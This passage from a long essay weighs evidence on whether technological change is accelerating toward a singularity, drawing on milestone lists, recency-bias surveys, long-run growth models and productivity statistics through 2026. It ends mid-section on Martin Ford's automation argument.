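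A trend that fits past milestones can be tested against future ones. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, compares two forecasts he made from the 28 milestones. He defines a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the length of the calm that follows. He assumes that all 28 are equally important, so the change each one brings is inversely proportional to the gap after it. In one forecast the change per milestone keeps growing exponentially, so the gaps keep shrinking, while in the other it follows a bell-shaped curve, so the gaps start to lengthen.

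| Next milestones after the Internet (1995) | Exponential forecast | Bell-curve forecast |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 |
| Fifth | 2021 | 2515 |

In the exponential forecast, each gap between milestones is about 47 per cent as long as the one before. The gaps add up to about 27 years, so infinitely many milestones would have to arrive by around 2022. In his update for a symposium in 2021, Modis reported that five milestones should have appeared in twenty years if the trend had held, but none had. He saw many smaller advances, but none comparable to the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy.

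This is the clearest failure of the milestone trend. It is also partly a matter of opinion, because Modis decided what counted as a milestone and had already argued that the singularity could not happen. Someone who believed in the singularity might have counted the smartphone, social media or the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Modis mentions a woman who told him that Facebook was as important as the Internet, and asks whether people a thousand years from now will have heard of either. That is a fair question, but it also applies to his own list. One of his 28 milestones groups the transistor and nuclear energy with the Cold War and Sputnik, and a historian in the year 3000 might not consider Sputnik as important as the fall of Rome.

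Some milestones may also be missing because people need time to recognize them. Modis replies that people saw the importance of the Internet as it spread, and saw the importance of nuclear energy even earlier. This is persuasive for technologies that millions of people use, but less so for scientific discoveries whose applications come decades later. A delay in recognition could more easily explain one or two missing milestones than five.

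### Would recent AI count?

Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, now counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the Internet. That seems reasonable, given how quickly people took up chatbots and how much companies have since spent on AI. But the exponential forecast was still wrong, because it had placed the first milestone fourteen years earlier and four more by 2021.

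The AI milestone does not fit the bell curve well either, since the curve's forecast was 2033. In his earlier paper, Modis had expected the 2033 milestone to be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, perhaps along with a human mission to Mars. He later counted AI alone and made the date ten years earlier. He treats the result as support for his view that change has peaked, and expects the next comparable milestone between 2050 and 2052.

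The peak has also moved. The first bell curve peaked in the mid-1990s, while the new one peaks three-quarters of the way from the Internet to AI, or around 2016. Modis concluded in 2002 that humanity was "sitting on top of the world" and says that AI has reinforced this conclusion. But a bell curve will usually peak near the date of the study if the data rise steeply until shortly before then and the last gap or two don't shrink as fast. Kelly's description of a mirage that moves with the observer may therefore fit Modis's peak as well as Kurzweil's singularity.

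The new data do not reduce the problem of a shared viewpoint. Modis wrote to more than a hundred Nobel laureates, but the 128 events in the new study come mainly from four lists: Sagan's, one from the biochemist Paul Boyer, one that Modis wrote with a colleague, and one from ChatGPT, which he checked and edited. A few scientists then looked at the combined list and each suggested one or two additions. ChatGPT learned mostly from text written in recent decades, so its list probably summarizes how people today see history.

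The importance of AI is also unknown under Modis's own method, because the change a milestone brings depends on the time until the next one. If another comparable event came in 2028, AI would have brought far more change than he estimates, which would cast serious doubt on the bell curve.

### Korotayev's hyperbola

Andrey Korotayev, a Russian social scientist, gave the most careful defence of the milestone data. He reanalysed the series in Kurzweil's book and found that a simple formula, which Kurzweil had not used, fits it almost perfectly. In the formula, the rate at which milestones arrive is a constant divided by the number of years left until 2029. This is hyperbolic growth, with the rate rising without limit as 2029 approaches.

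Two other findings give this result more weight. The physicist Alexander Panov compiled a series of milestones without drawing on Kurzweil's, and the same kind of formula fits it, with a final date of 2027. The 1960 model of world population that Thorstad uses as a warning is also a hyperbola, with a final date of about 2026. Estimates of ancient populations are uncertain, but unlike lists of milestones, they do not depend on what later generations found memorable. The series are also plausibly linked, since more people can have more ideas, and better technology can feed more people.

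Korotayev interprets the final date as a turning point, after which the long acceleration gives way to a slowdown, rather than as the start of a runaway singularity. His conclusion is closer to Modis's than to Kurzweil's, although he thinks the past acceleration was real and followed a law.

The final date is less certain than the close fit suggests. Moving it from 2000 to 2029 changes the distance to the Renaissance by about 5 per cent and the distance to the invention of agriculture by less than 0.2 per cent, so only the last few milestones can be used to choose between the two dates. The most important gap is the 45 years between the cluster around DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy and the one around the Internet. With a final date of 2000, this gap takes up 90 per cent of the time between the earlier cluster and the end, far more than any other gap does. With a final date of 2029,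 it takes up 57 per cent, which is normal. Modis's preference for the bell curve also relies on this gap, because it belongs to the one milestone that his exponential curve fits badly. Both analyses therefore depend heavily on a single interval between two clusters whose dates are averages.

A more basic difficulty is that forgetting also produces a hyperbola. In the worked example, events appear on the list at a rate of 2 divided by their age, which is Korotayev's formula with the date of the list in place of 2029. Kurzweil's and Panov's series both date from around the beginning of this century, so the two explanations predict final dates only a few decades apart. Lists written in 1800 or 1900 could distinguish between them, because each list should point to roughly the 2020s if the law is real, but to the year it was written if forgetting creates the pattern.

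The curve can also be tested against later events. If each gap is half of the time remaining until 2029, the milestones after the Internet should fall in 2012, 2020, 2024, 2026 and 2027. A sympathetic reader could match the first three to the breakthrough of deep learning in image recognition, the language model GPT-3 and the first reasoning models. But Modis treats all of these as parts of one milestone, dated 2023. A match is weak support as long as people can divide AI into three milestones or combine it into one after they know what the curve predicts. The population series doesn't depend on such choices, and it left its hyperbola decades ago. The growth rate of world population has been falling since the late 1960s.

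### How much of the slope could be real?

The constant rate in the worked example cannot hold for all of human history. It would require 9,000 events between 100,000 and 10,000 years ago that were as important as those of recent centuries. For most of that time there were probably only a few million people alive, with no writing and little contact between groups. It is implausible that they made and forgot thousands of inventions as important as the printing press, so some of the acceleration on Kurzweil's chart must be real.

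The chart cannot show how much of the acceleration is real, because it reflects the true rate of events multiplied by the chance that an author lists them. Suppose the true rate and the chance of being listed are each inversely proportional to the square root of an event's age. The chart would then look the same as if authors were equally likely to list events of any age and the true rate had risen a thousandfold between 100,000 and 100 years ago, but the true rate would have risen only about 32-fold. Choosing between these histories requires evidence from outside lists of great events, such as long-run estimates of output and population.

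Modis responds to the charge of forgetting by arguing that events of the very highest importance should be remembered, and that his forecasts depend mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too recent for any event of that rank to have been lost. He is probably right that none has been forgotten. But recency bias can also add minor recent events to a list, and six milestones leave only five gaps from which to judge the trend.

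With AI included, there are only three gaps since 1900, and these matter most for the future. They last 50, 45 and 28 years, getting shorter as Kurzweil would expect. But even if milestones had arrived at random throughout that period, with no acceleration, three gaps would each be shorter than the last one time in six.

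## Do people give recent changes too much weight?

The recency objection depends on people listing old events less readily than recent ones of equal importance. Psychologists have tested this by asking students in many countries to name the most important events in history. The students heavily favoured the past century. This is partly reasonable, because far more people were alive to make history in the twentieth century than in any earlier one. People also make the opposite mistake of overlooking recent changes they have got used to.

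### What students remember of world history

*Social representations of events and people in world history across 12 cultures* (Liu, Goldstein-Hawes and colleagues, 2005) used open-ended questions to ask people in six Asian and six Western samples for the most important events in world history and the most influential people of the last 1,000 years. More than two-thirds of the answers named events or people from the past hundred years.

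Liu, Paez and colleagues (2009), in *Representing World History in the 21st Century*, repeated the survey between 2003 and 2006 with about 1,580 university students in twelve more countries. The students had to imagine teaching a seminar on world history and name the seven most important events. On average, 72 per cent of the events they named came from the twentieth or twenty-first century, and another 7 per cent from the nineteenth. The share since 1900 ranged from 62 per cent in Russia to 96 per cent in East Timor, which became independent only in 2002. Even in India, which has one of the world's oldest continuous civilizations, the ten most common answers included nothing earlier than the First World War.

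About a quarter of all the years that people have lived since the invention of writing were lived in the twentieth century. If every year of human life were equally likely to produce a great event, that century would supply about 25 per cent of the list, not 72 per cent. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because two world wars may have made the century exceptional.

The change between the two surveys is better evidence of bias. In the 1990s data, the French Revolution was among the top ten events in eight of the twelve samples. In the later survey, it was in the top ten in three samples, while the attacks of 11 September 2001 were in nine and the Iraq War was in eight. The Iraq War had begun in 2003, at most three years before the students ranked it. The French Revolution had not become less important in a decade. The surveys covered different countries, which may explain some of the change,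 and Liu and colleagues thought the new events might have displaced the old ones only temporarily. They inferred that students had learned about the recent events from the media and conversation, because textbooks had not yet had time to cover them.

Being recent was not enough to put an event on the list. The Asian tsunami of 2004 received enormous coverage but reached the top ten only in India and Indonesia, which it had struck, though at least one sample had answered before it happened. Wars and other collective violence made up 48 per cent of the events named, and other political events 27 per cent. The surveys are therefore better evidence of how people remember wars and politics than of how they remember inventions.

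### Recall and judgement

People may leave an old event off a list because they think it is unimportant or because it does not come to mind. To separate these explanations, Techio, Bobowik and colleagues, in *Social representations of history, wars and politics*, gave 1,179 students in seven countries in Latin America, Europe and Africa a list of 40 events and asked them to rate the importance of each from 1 to 7. They included the printing press and the Thirty Years War as examples of hugely important events that had not stood out in the earlier surveys.

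When the students could see the list, they showed a weaker preference for recent events. They rated the Second World War above earlier wars and revolutions, but they did not rate wars and political events above the Industrial Revolution. Much of the bias in the open surveys therefore seems to come from recall. The people who compiled the milestone lists used in Kurzweil's chart could consult reference books, so the bias in those lists is probably smaller than in the students' unaided answers.

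Pennebaker, Páez and Deschamps (2006) come closer to measuring the size of the bias. They asked about the last 10, 100 and 1,000 years. The table compares their results, as summarized by Techio and colleagues, with what we would expect if important events were spread evenly over calendar years or over all the years people have lived. The last column uses rough estimates of world population: 300 million in the year 1000, 1 billion in 1800, 1.65 billion in 1900 and 6.1 billion in 2000.

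| Period | Most recent tenth | Top ten events from that tenth | Expected from time alone | Expected from population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 100 years | 3 | 1 | 3.8 |
| 100 years | 10 years | 3 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 10 years | 1 year | at least 4 | 1 | 1.1 |

Over 1,000 years, the most recent century has three times as many events as it would if they were spread evenly over time, but fewer than it would if they were spread in proportion to population. Recency bias isn't needed to explain that result. Over ten years, population hardly changes and the pace of history has little time to increase, yet at least four of the ten events come from the latest year, when an even spread would give it one. Unless the survey followed an exceptional year, that excess is almost entirely recency bias.

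Imperfect memory could also explain the result for 1,000 years. If important events came at a constant rate and the chance of naming one was inversely proportional to the square root of its age, the most recent tenth of the period would supply 32 per cent of the list. That is nearly the same share as a growing population would produce if people had perfect memory. A list of ten is also a coarse measure, because one more or one fewer recent event changes the share by ten percentage points.

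### How long the bias lasts

Techio and colleagues attribute the bias partly to conversation within families. When researchers ask about traumatic events in a family's past, people usually go back no further than their grandparents. In Russia, families still remember the Second World War because those who lived through it told their children and grandchildren, but family memories of the First World War and the Russian Revolution have largely faded. After about three generations, people depend on books, schools and ceremonies to remember an event.

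If this explanation is right, attention to an event should drop steeply in the first century after it and more slowly after that. This could make the milestones on a list cluster in the last few decades. It could not explain why the milestones on Kurzweil's chart also get closer together from a million to ten thousand years ago, because family memories don't go back that far.

People may also favour the years of their youth over the most recent years. The New Republic described two studies by Koppel and Berntsen on when people expect the most important public event of a lifetime to happen. About 80 per cent of respondents in the first study chose an age between 11 and 30, and the second, with more objective wording, found a similar pattern. The surveys of world history cannot separate this "youth bias" from recency bias, because the students' average age was between about 20 and 26 in every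 country of the later survey, so their youth was also the recent past. Older authors would show the difference, because youth bias should make their milestones cluster around a time several decades before they wrote.

### Better records of the recent past

A list can favour recent times even if its author has a perfect memory. Palaeontologists call a version of this problem the "pull of the recent". They often count a group of animals as present for the whole time between its oldest and latest known appearances, even if they have found no fossils from the years between. Biologists know today's animals far better than palaeontologists know those of any past age, so palaeontologists can more often fill the gaps in the record of a group that survives today.

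Suppose 100 genera (groups of closely related species) lived in an ancient period and 100 in a recent one. In each period, 30 per cent of the genera left known fossils from that period. If the ancient genera left no later traces, palaeontologists count 30. Suppose half of the recent genera are still alive and also have older fossils. Palaeontologists count all 50 of these, because they must have lived through the recent period, plus 15 of the other 50, or 65 in total. Diversity seems to have more than doubled, although it has not changed. Palaeontologists can reduce the error by leaving living animals out of the count.

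Archaeologists face a similar problem with early technology. Stone tools can last for a million years, while wood, rope and cloth usually rot, so many early inventions have probably left no trace, and better recall would not recover them. An author of a milestone list could copy the palaeontologists' correction by ending the list a generation or two before the present, but this would remove the period in which Kurzweil sees the fastest change.

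### The grandmother and the long list

In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Nordmann (2008) denied that technological progress had sped up. His grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics, most vaccines, nuclear power and computers. During her lifetime, child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80 per cent. Nordmann, born in 1956, had mainly seen computing develop. He thought the contraceptive pill had been as profound as computing, but that reproductive technology was not accelerating. In his view, the moon landings had led to little, and biotechnology and nanotechnology had not affected his life.

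The comparison is uneven because Nordmann's grandmother had about 80 years to see change, while he had about 52 by the time he wrote. He was also writing only a year after the first iPhone and 14 years before ChatGPT.

Many readers replied that Nordmann had stopped noticing what was new. One of them, TomC, at first shared Nordmann's impression, but when he tried to list what had changed since about 1957, he came up with well over a hundred items, including container shipping, heart pacemakers, MRI scans, satellite navigation, cash machines and email. Another reader, E. Koreman, argued that people had become used to rapid change. Koreman said nanotechnology was already in toothpaste, textiles and paint, where Nordmann would probably never notice it.

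TomC's change of mind illustrates the bias towards overlooking familiar change. Nordmann's grandmother was one of the first people in her neighbourhood to own a car, in 1924, and people easily notice a change like that. A better hospital scanner or a new way of loading ships can matter a great deal without giving most people anything to remember. Nordmann's account of his grandmother's time may also overlook important changes. The inventions he named did not include plumbing and sewers, which one reader credited with most of the fall in child mortality.

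But a long list does not show that change was faster. TomC counted eight-track tapes, cassettes, compact discs and MP3 players separately, while Nordmann gave plastics and most vaccines one entry each. Some of TomC's items, such as pagers and floppy disks, would probably not make a list of major changes today, so he may have had recency bias too. The reader Julien Couvreur joked that Nordmann's illustrated timeline had a very large light bulb and a very small personal computer, and asked what the measure was supposed to be.

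Even a reliable statistic does not settle that question. Suppose child mortality fell from 150 deaths per 1,000 children to 30 in the grandmother's lifetime, and then from 30 to 6 in her grandson's. Both falls are 80 per cent, so the proportional rate of progress has not changed. But the earlier fall saves 120 children in every 1,000, and the later one saves 24. Nordmann asks how much technology changes people's lives, and on that measure steady proportional progress can look like a slowdown.

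The answer also depends on where people live. Stephen Meadows pointed out that people in India and China were moving from farm work to smartphones within one generation. Nordmann's comparison concerns countries that had already been through most of that change, so it cannot show that change had slowed worldwide.

Koreman suggested judging the pace of change by how well people can predict it, which is closer to Vinge's idea of the singularity. He had read old articles about the future and found those from the 1890s quite accurate and later ones less so. He relied on a blog that reprinted old articles, and its author may have preferred early forecasts that came true. Useful evidence would require scoring a fair sample of forecasts.

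### More events, better records or better recall?

Couvreur also raised the simplest reason to expect a real increase. If the population doubles and people can communicate, there are more minds to make discoveries, so the number of important events would rise even if each person were no more inventive than before. That increase should appear in every fair list, whenever it was written. Better records would also affect every list, but only because authors know more about some periods than others. Better recall should matter less when people choose from a prepared list, as it did in the survey by Techio and colleagues.

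The surveys suggest that recall alone is too weak to explain Kurzweil's chart. If the chance of recalling an event fell with the square root of its age, which is consistent with the answers for the last 1,000 years, better records and a real rise in the number of events would still have to account for a 32-fold increase between 100,000 and 100 years ago. Population growth could easily account for that increase, since the population grew several hundredfold between the beginning of agriculture and the early twentieth century.

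Recency bias can explain why the last few decades seem to contain so many great events and why so many generations think their own time is special, but not measured trends such as the falling price of computing or the longer tasks that AI models now complete. In reply to Nordmann, Robin Hanson accepted that it was reasonable to question whether progress had accelerated over the past century, but said there were other reasons to expect a singularity.

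If population growth caused most of the real increase, the trend by itself gives little reason to expect a singularity. Population growth is slowing, so the number of people who can make discoveries will not keep multiplying as it did. For the acceleration to continue, each person would have to make more discoveries, or machines would have to take over the work.

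## What do growth and research statistics show?

World output, population and research spending can be used to test whether change has sped up without relying on which events people find memorable. They show acceleration over ten thousand years, though the oldest figures are partly guesswork. Figures for the past 150 years are much more reliable, and they show steady or slowing growth in the richest countries.

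### A feedback between people and ideas

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer built a model in which larger populations make more discoveries. Any number of people can use an idea at once, so each new idea can make everyone more productive. Until about 1800, most of the extra output went to feeding a larger population. In Kremer's model, the growth rate of population rises in proportion to its size, which makes the growth hyperbolic.

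One of Kremer's tests did not need estimates of ancient populations. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from Eurasia and Africa, and from each other. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have been more technologically advanced by the time Europeans reconnected them. The ranking of the four regions by technology did match their ranking by size, which would happen by chance one time in 24. The regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals that people could domesticate, so the test supports Kremer but does not exclude other explanations.

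David Roodman, then at the research funder Open Philanthropy, applied the same idea to output. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, began with an output of $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC (4 million people living on $400 a year each, in 1990 dollars) and ended with $73.6 trillion in 2019. Leaving out random shocks and a small term for depreciation, his model is

growth rate = *s* × *Y*^*B*

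where *Y* is world output and *s* is a constant. Growth is exponential if *B* is zero. If *B* is even slightly above zero, output reaches infinity at a finite date. Roodman estimated *B* at 0.55, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 per cent.

He added random shocks because plagues and wars can delay growth by centuries. He hoped the shocks would make an infinite future possible rather than inevitable, but they did not. Starting from the output of 2019, the median year of explosion was 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance that no explosion would ever come was about 1 in 10^69.

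That last figure assumes that the model is exactly right, which Roodman does not believe. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable, and that output could either rise enormously, most plausibly through AI, or collapse. When he added natural resources that growth uses up to the model, the simulated explosion turned into a crash. The results also depend on where the data begin. In his technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, humanity has a 98 per cent chance of never taking off if the data start a million years ago, but take-off is almost certain if they start in 10,000 BC.

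Roodman also tested the model against history by fitting it to the data up to one date and simulating what came next. If the model were right, the actual figures would have been equally likely to fall at any percentile of the simulations. Instead, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, which means that growth in the nineteenth century was faster than the model predicted. All four figures since 1990 were low, so growth in recent decades has been slower than predicted.

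The gap between actual growth and the growth the formula implies is widening. Without the shocks, the formula implies growth of about 6.5 per cent in 2019 and nearly 9 per cent in 2026, but the world economy has been growing by about 3 per cent a year. At that rate, the explosion was 28 years away in 2019 and is still 25 years away in 2026, so its date has moved from 2047 to 2051. Much like Kevin Kelly's mirage, it recedes by about half a year every year.

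### One smooth curve or a few jumps?

Robin Hanson (2000) read similar data differently, describing the history of world output as a series of exponential growth modes, which he called hunting, farming and industry. A combination of the three fits the data with an average error below 2 per cent, less than the uncertainty in the data. Output doubled roughly every 250,000 years under hunting, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry.

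Growth therefore became about 280 times faster in the first transition and 60 times faster in the second. Another jump of either size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson expects such a change within a century or so, and thinks the transition would take less than five years. He extrapolates from two transitions, and he calls the data on the earliest eras "pretty poor".

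Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, thinks the data are too poor to support the smooth curve. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He agrees that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he found almost no evidence that this continued an older hyperbolic trend. He concluded that a one-off transition fits at least as well.

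The older book is Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas of population history, which Roodman also used. Guinnane (2023) objects that McEvedy and Jones often inferred a population's size from their view of its economy. Where they did, the data cannot independently confirm a theory about how economies and populations grow together. Historians' assumptions can therefore affect the statistics for ancient times too, though less directly than they affect a list of great events.

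Paul Christiano, who defended faster-than-exponential growth against Ed Felten, showed in his reply to Garfinkel how much the evidence for acceleration depends on the population estimate for the year 1. If population grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have produced a 13,000-fold increase. That is far more than anyone believes, so growth must have sped up. But if the estimate for the year 1 is too low, and population only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives an earlier increase of about 100-fold, which is believable without any acceleration. One of the standard databases puts the uncertainty for the year 1 at 75 per cent in either direction, so an error of that size is quite possible.

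Christiano accepted that this removes one of the data points for a smooth curve. He still preferred the curve, because it needs fewer assumptions than three separate exponentials and because the better data since 1500 show growth rising gradually. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries would look gradual too. He thinks foraging, farming and industrial societies grew for such different reasons that one equation is unlikely to cover them all.

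A series of jumps in growth can point to a singularity, as a smooth curve can. In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman said he was open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes. But he added that Hanson's series also leads to a singularity if it continues, because the economy would double in days or weeks in the next growth mode and in seconds in the one after that. The strongest skeptical version of the jump theory is that the jumps are over. Roodman takes that possibility seriously, and two or three past jumps cannot show whether there will be another.

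### Why growth became steady

Output per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7 per cent a year since 1820. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) finds that output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for about 150 years, although growth in world output accelerated over the previous 10,000 years. He explains both facts by the demographic transition, in which families have fewer children as they get richer. After this transition, extra output no longer led to extra people, so the feedback in Kremer's model stopped.

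In an example in Roodman's technical paper, whether growth can explode depends on whether population rises with output. The number φ represents the effect of past discoveries on later ones. Each doubling of technology multiplies the improvement from a dollar of research by 2^φ. Roodman estimates φ at about −3 from American data collected by Bloom and colleagues, so each doubling cuts that improvement to an eighth of its previous size. If extra output also raises population, growth can still explode as long as φ is above −9. If population stops responding to output and everything else stays the same, the threshold rises to about −1.6. The estimate of −3 is below that threshold, so research gets harder fast enough to prevent an explosion.

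The same theory can therefore explain both the old acceleration and the modern steadiness. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* makes this point about models in which new ideas get harder to find. In these models, even steady exponential growth requires an exponentially growing population, so the lack of acceleration since 1880 is expected and doesn't show that the feedback could never return. It would return if extra output could buy more artificial researchers, as it once allowed people to raise more children.

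Roodman is less sure that population explains the steadiness. Population growth in the United States fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, yet growth per person hardly changed. This is probably partly because a rising share of people went into research, and that share cannot rise for ever.

If growth rates peaked with the Industrial Revolution and its aftermath, the great break in history may already have happened. DeLong (2013), in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, endorses the statistician Cosma Shalizi's view that the singularity was the long nineteenth century, and doubts that such profound change will come so quickly again. Roodman's three high figures between 1820 and 1913 fit this view.

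### More research for less growth

Robert Gordon's *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) makes the best-known case that progress has slowed. Gordon measures innovation by growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain.

| Period | Growth of US total factor productivity per year |
|---|---|
| 1920–1970 | 1.89% |
| 1970–1994 | 0.57% |
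| 1994–2004 | 1.03% |
| 2004–2014 | 0.40% |

Gordon attributes the half-century of fast growth to electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water, modern chemicals and medicine. These transformed nearly every part of daily life, which could happen only once. He thinks computers mainly changed entertainment, communication and information processing, and that most of their effect on productivity was over by 2004. His figures, which don't depend on anyone's memory, are consistent with Nordmann's impression that his grandmother saw more change than he did.

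Official statistics could still understate growth, because they handle better quality and new products badly and hardly count free services. Brad DeLong once allowed for this by assuming that quality and variety had added a further quadrupling to world output between 1800 and 2000, or about 0.7 percentage points of growth a year. But products were improving before 1970 as well, so mismeasurement can explain the slowdown only if the error has grown since then. To cancel the whole fall between Gordon's first two periods, the understatement of annual growth would have to be about 1.3 percentage points larger after 1970 than before.

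The economic historian Joel Mokyr objects to the forecast more than to the figures. In *The Past and the Future of Innovation* (2017), he questions the revived fear of slow growth. He has long argued that science advances when it gets better tools, as it did with the telescope and the microscope, and that computers are tools of this kind. If so, a period of slow growth could come before a burst of discovery. This is a reason not to extrapolate from Gordon's table, but Mokyr cannot say when the burst would come or how large it would be.

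Bloom and colleagues found that the effective number of researchers in the United States had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth had fallen by almost half. Each researcher therefore contributed about 41 times less growth than before. Thorstad gives examples from medicine and agriculture. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. In rich countries, spending on agricultural research rose by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991 while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent, so each dollar produced little more than half as much yield growth.

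In *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), the physicist Jonathan Huebner calculated that innovation per head peaked in 1873. He took about 7,200 innovations from a reference book on the history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by world population. By his own time, the rate had fallen to about seven innovations a year per billion people, roughly the same as in 1600, and he projected that it would reach the level of the Dark Ages by 2024.

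His numerator is a list of events and has the usual problems of such lists, though recency bias should have hidden a decline rather than created one. The denominator is a larger problem. Much of the population growth after 1873 took place in poor countries where few people had the chance to do research, so innovation per head could fall even if every laboratory worked as well as before. The futurist John Smart also replied that innovation was moving inside machines, where the compilers of such books seldom notice it. A constant rate per head also means a rising total as the population grows. Seven innovations per billion people came to about 4 a year in 1600 and about 45 a year in 2005.

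In *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk analysed 45 million scientific papers and 3.9 million patents instead of choosing events by hand. Their index scores each paper using the later works that cite it or its references. A later work counts as +1 if it cites the paper but none of its references, −1 if it cites both, and 0 if it cites only the references. The paper's score is the average of these values, which is near 1 if the paper makes its predecessors obsolete. Between 1945 and 2010, the average score for papers fell by more than 90 per cent in every broad field.

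Holst and colleagues (2024) argued that faulty records caused most of this decline. If a database contains no references for a paper, no later work can be recorded as citing them, so the paper gets the maximum score of 1. Such gaps are more common in old records. Suppose true disruptiveness stayed at 0.05 while the share of papers without recorded references fell from 20 per cent to 2. The average score would still fall from 0.24 to 0.07, a drop of about 70 per cent. Park and colleagues replied that the decline remains when they remove these papers or adjust for them. The direction of the trend may therefore be real, but its originally reported size is not reliable. Park and colleagues had also found that the number of highly disruptive works stayed about the same, so the falling average partly reflects growth in the number of less disruptive papers.

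Bloom, Huebner and Park all measure progress relative to the number of researchers, people or papers, which has grown enormously. Their results show that progress has fallen relative to these numbers, but not that total progress, which people experience as the pace of change, has collapsed. The decline is a problem for an acceleration that relies on human researchers, whose numbers cannot multiply 23-fold in every lifetime. It matters less if AI can do the research and companies can copy it as cheaply as other software. In that case, the returns to research within AI matter more.

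### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that an acceleration in growth was approaching. He considered two routes by which cheap computing could make the whole economy grow faster and faster.

First, rapid productivity growth in information goods could raise overall growth through what people buy. If productivity in these goods rises by 20 per cent a year and they make up 5 per cent of spending, they add one percentage point to growth. If people spend a larger share of their income on them as prices fall, that contribution rises towards 20 points. If that share shrinks instead, as happened with food, the contribution fades and the slowest sectors limit overall growth.

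The second route is through production. Growth speeds up if information and machines can easily replace labour, because firms can then keep adding capital without running short of workers. If they only complement labour, the supply of workers limits growth. Whether computing power limits AI research also depends on how easily one input can replace another, but here the issue concerns the entire economy. Each route should be visible in ordinary statistics well before a singularity.

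| Expected sign | Nordhaus's result |
|---|---|
| Information goods take a growing share of spending | No |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No |
| The value of capital rises relative to output | No |
| Wages grow faster and faster | No |
| Capital receives a growing share of national income | Yes, slowly |
| Information makes up a growing share of all capital | Yes, slowly |

In Nordhaus's model, output grows so fast that wages rise even as labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. This is why the wage test is for rising wages, although people usually expect automation to lower them. Wages stay up because the model assumes that everyone remains employed, which Martin Ford disputes.

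Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, as he had in a first version in 2015. Even the two positive signs were changing so slowly that, at the same rate, a singularity would be about a century away. These signs are also ambiguous, because capital's share of income can rise without machines replacing workers, for example when large firms gain power over prices or workers lose bargaining power.

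His data end before generative AI became widespread. The trend he described in the income test has since continued, and in 2025 labour's share of American business output fell to its lowest level since records began in 1947. Productivity is the most important test, because every route to a singularity must eventually raise it.

### Productivity up to 2026

Output per hour in American business grew by about 2.8 per cent a year from 1947 to 1973 and about 1.5 per cent a year from then until 1995. Growth rose to about 3 per cent a year over the next decade, as firms learned to use computers and the internet, then fell back to about 1.5 per cent until the pandemic.

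In February 2026 the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity had risen by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade, and argued that the gains from AI were becoming visible. This was an early estimate for a single year. Even without AI, productivity also rises when firms hire cautiously while demand holds up. Brynjolfsson has a stake in the answer because he publicly bet Gordon that American productivity growth would average more than 1.8 per cent a year in the 2020s.

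Even if he wins, the figures would fall far short of a singularity. At 2.7 per cent a year, output per hour takes 26 years to double, and the United States kept up that pace for 25 years after the Second World War. The statistics so far fit a useful new technology of the kind that arrives every few decades.

Growth and research statistics are weaker evidence about the future than about the past, because new technologies have taken a long time to affect productivity. The economic historian Paul David showed this for electricity. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. Owners at first replaced one large steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains came in the 1920s, after owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged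 the factory around the flow of work. Computers followed a similar course. Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the surge in productivity began in 1995.

Firms that are reorganizing can look less productive for a while. They pay staff to redesign processes and learn new tools, but statisticians count little of that work as investment, so the costs appear before the benefits.

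A fast-growing sector can also go unnoticed in total growth figures because it starts small. Suppose a fully automated sector makes up 0.1 per cent of the economy and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 2 per cent. The whole economy grows by 2.1 per cent in the first year and 2.7 per cent in the fourth, which would look like an ordinary good year. Growth then reaches 4.8 per cent in the sixth year and 11.8 per cent in the eighth. Someone who ran Nordhaus's productivity test in the fourth year would probably have found no sign of acceleration, although growth would more than quadruple over the next four years.

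However, the two explanations for flat statistics support different forecasts. In the example, the sector can double every year because its growth does not depend on anyone else changing. If AI instead spreads as electricity did, firms will need decades to rebuild their work around it. The delay that hides its effect today would then also spread that effect over many years.

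## Could automation wreck the economy before a singularity?

Growth can explode in William Nordhaus's model partly because everyone keeps a job. In *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009), Martin Ford, who ran a software company, assumed instead that machines would one day take perhaps 40 or 50 per cent of the jobs of average workers, such as truck drivers, shop staff and insurance agents, and that these people would find no other work. In two pages near the end of the book, he applied this idea to the singularity and called the result the technology paradox.

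The argument has five premises:

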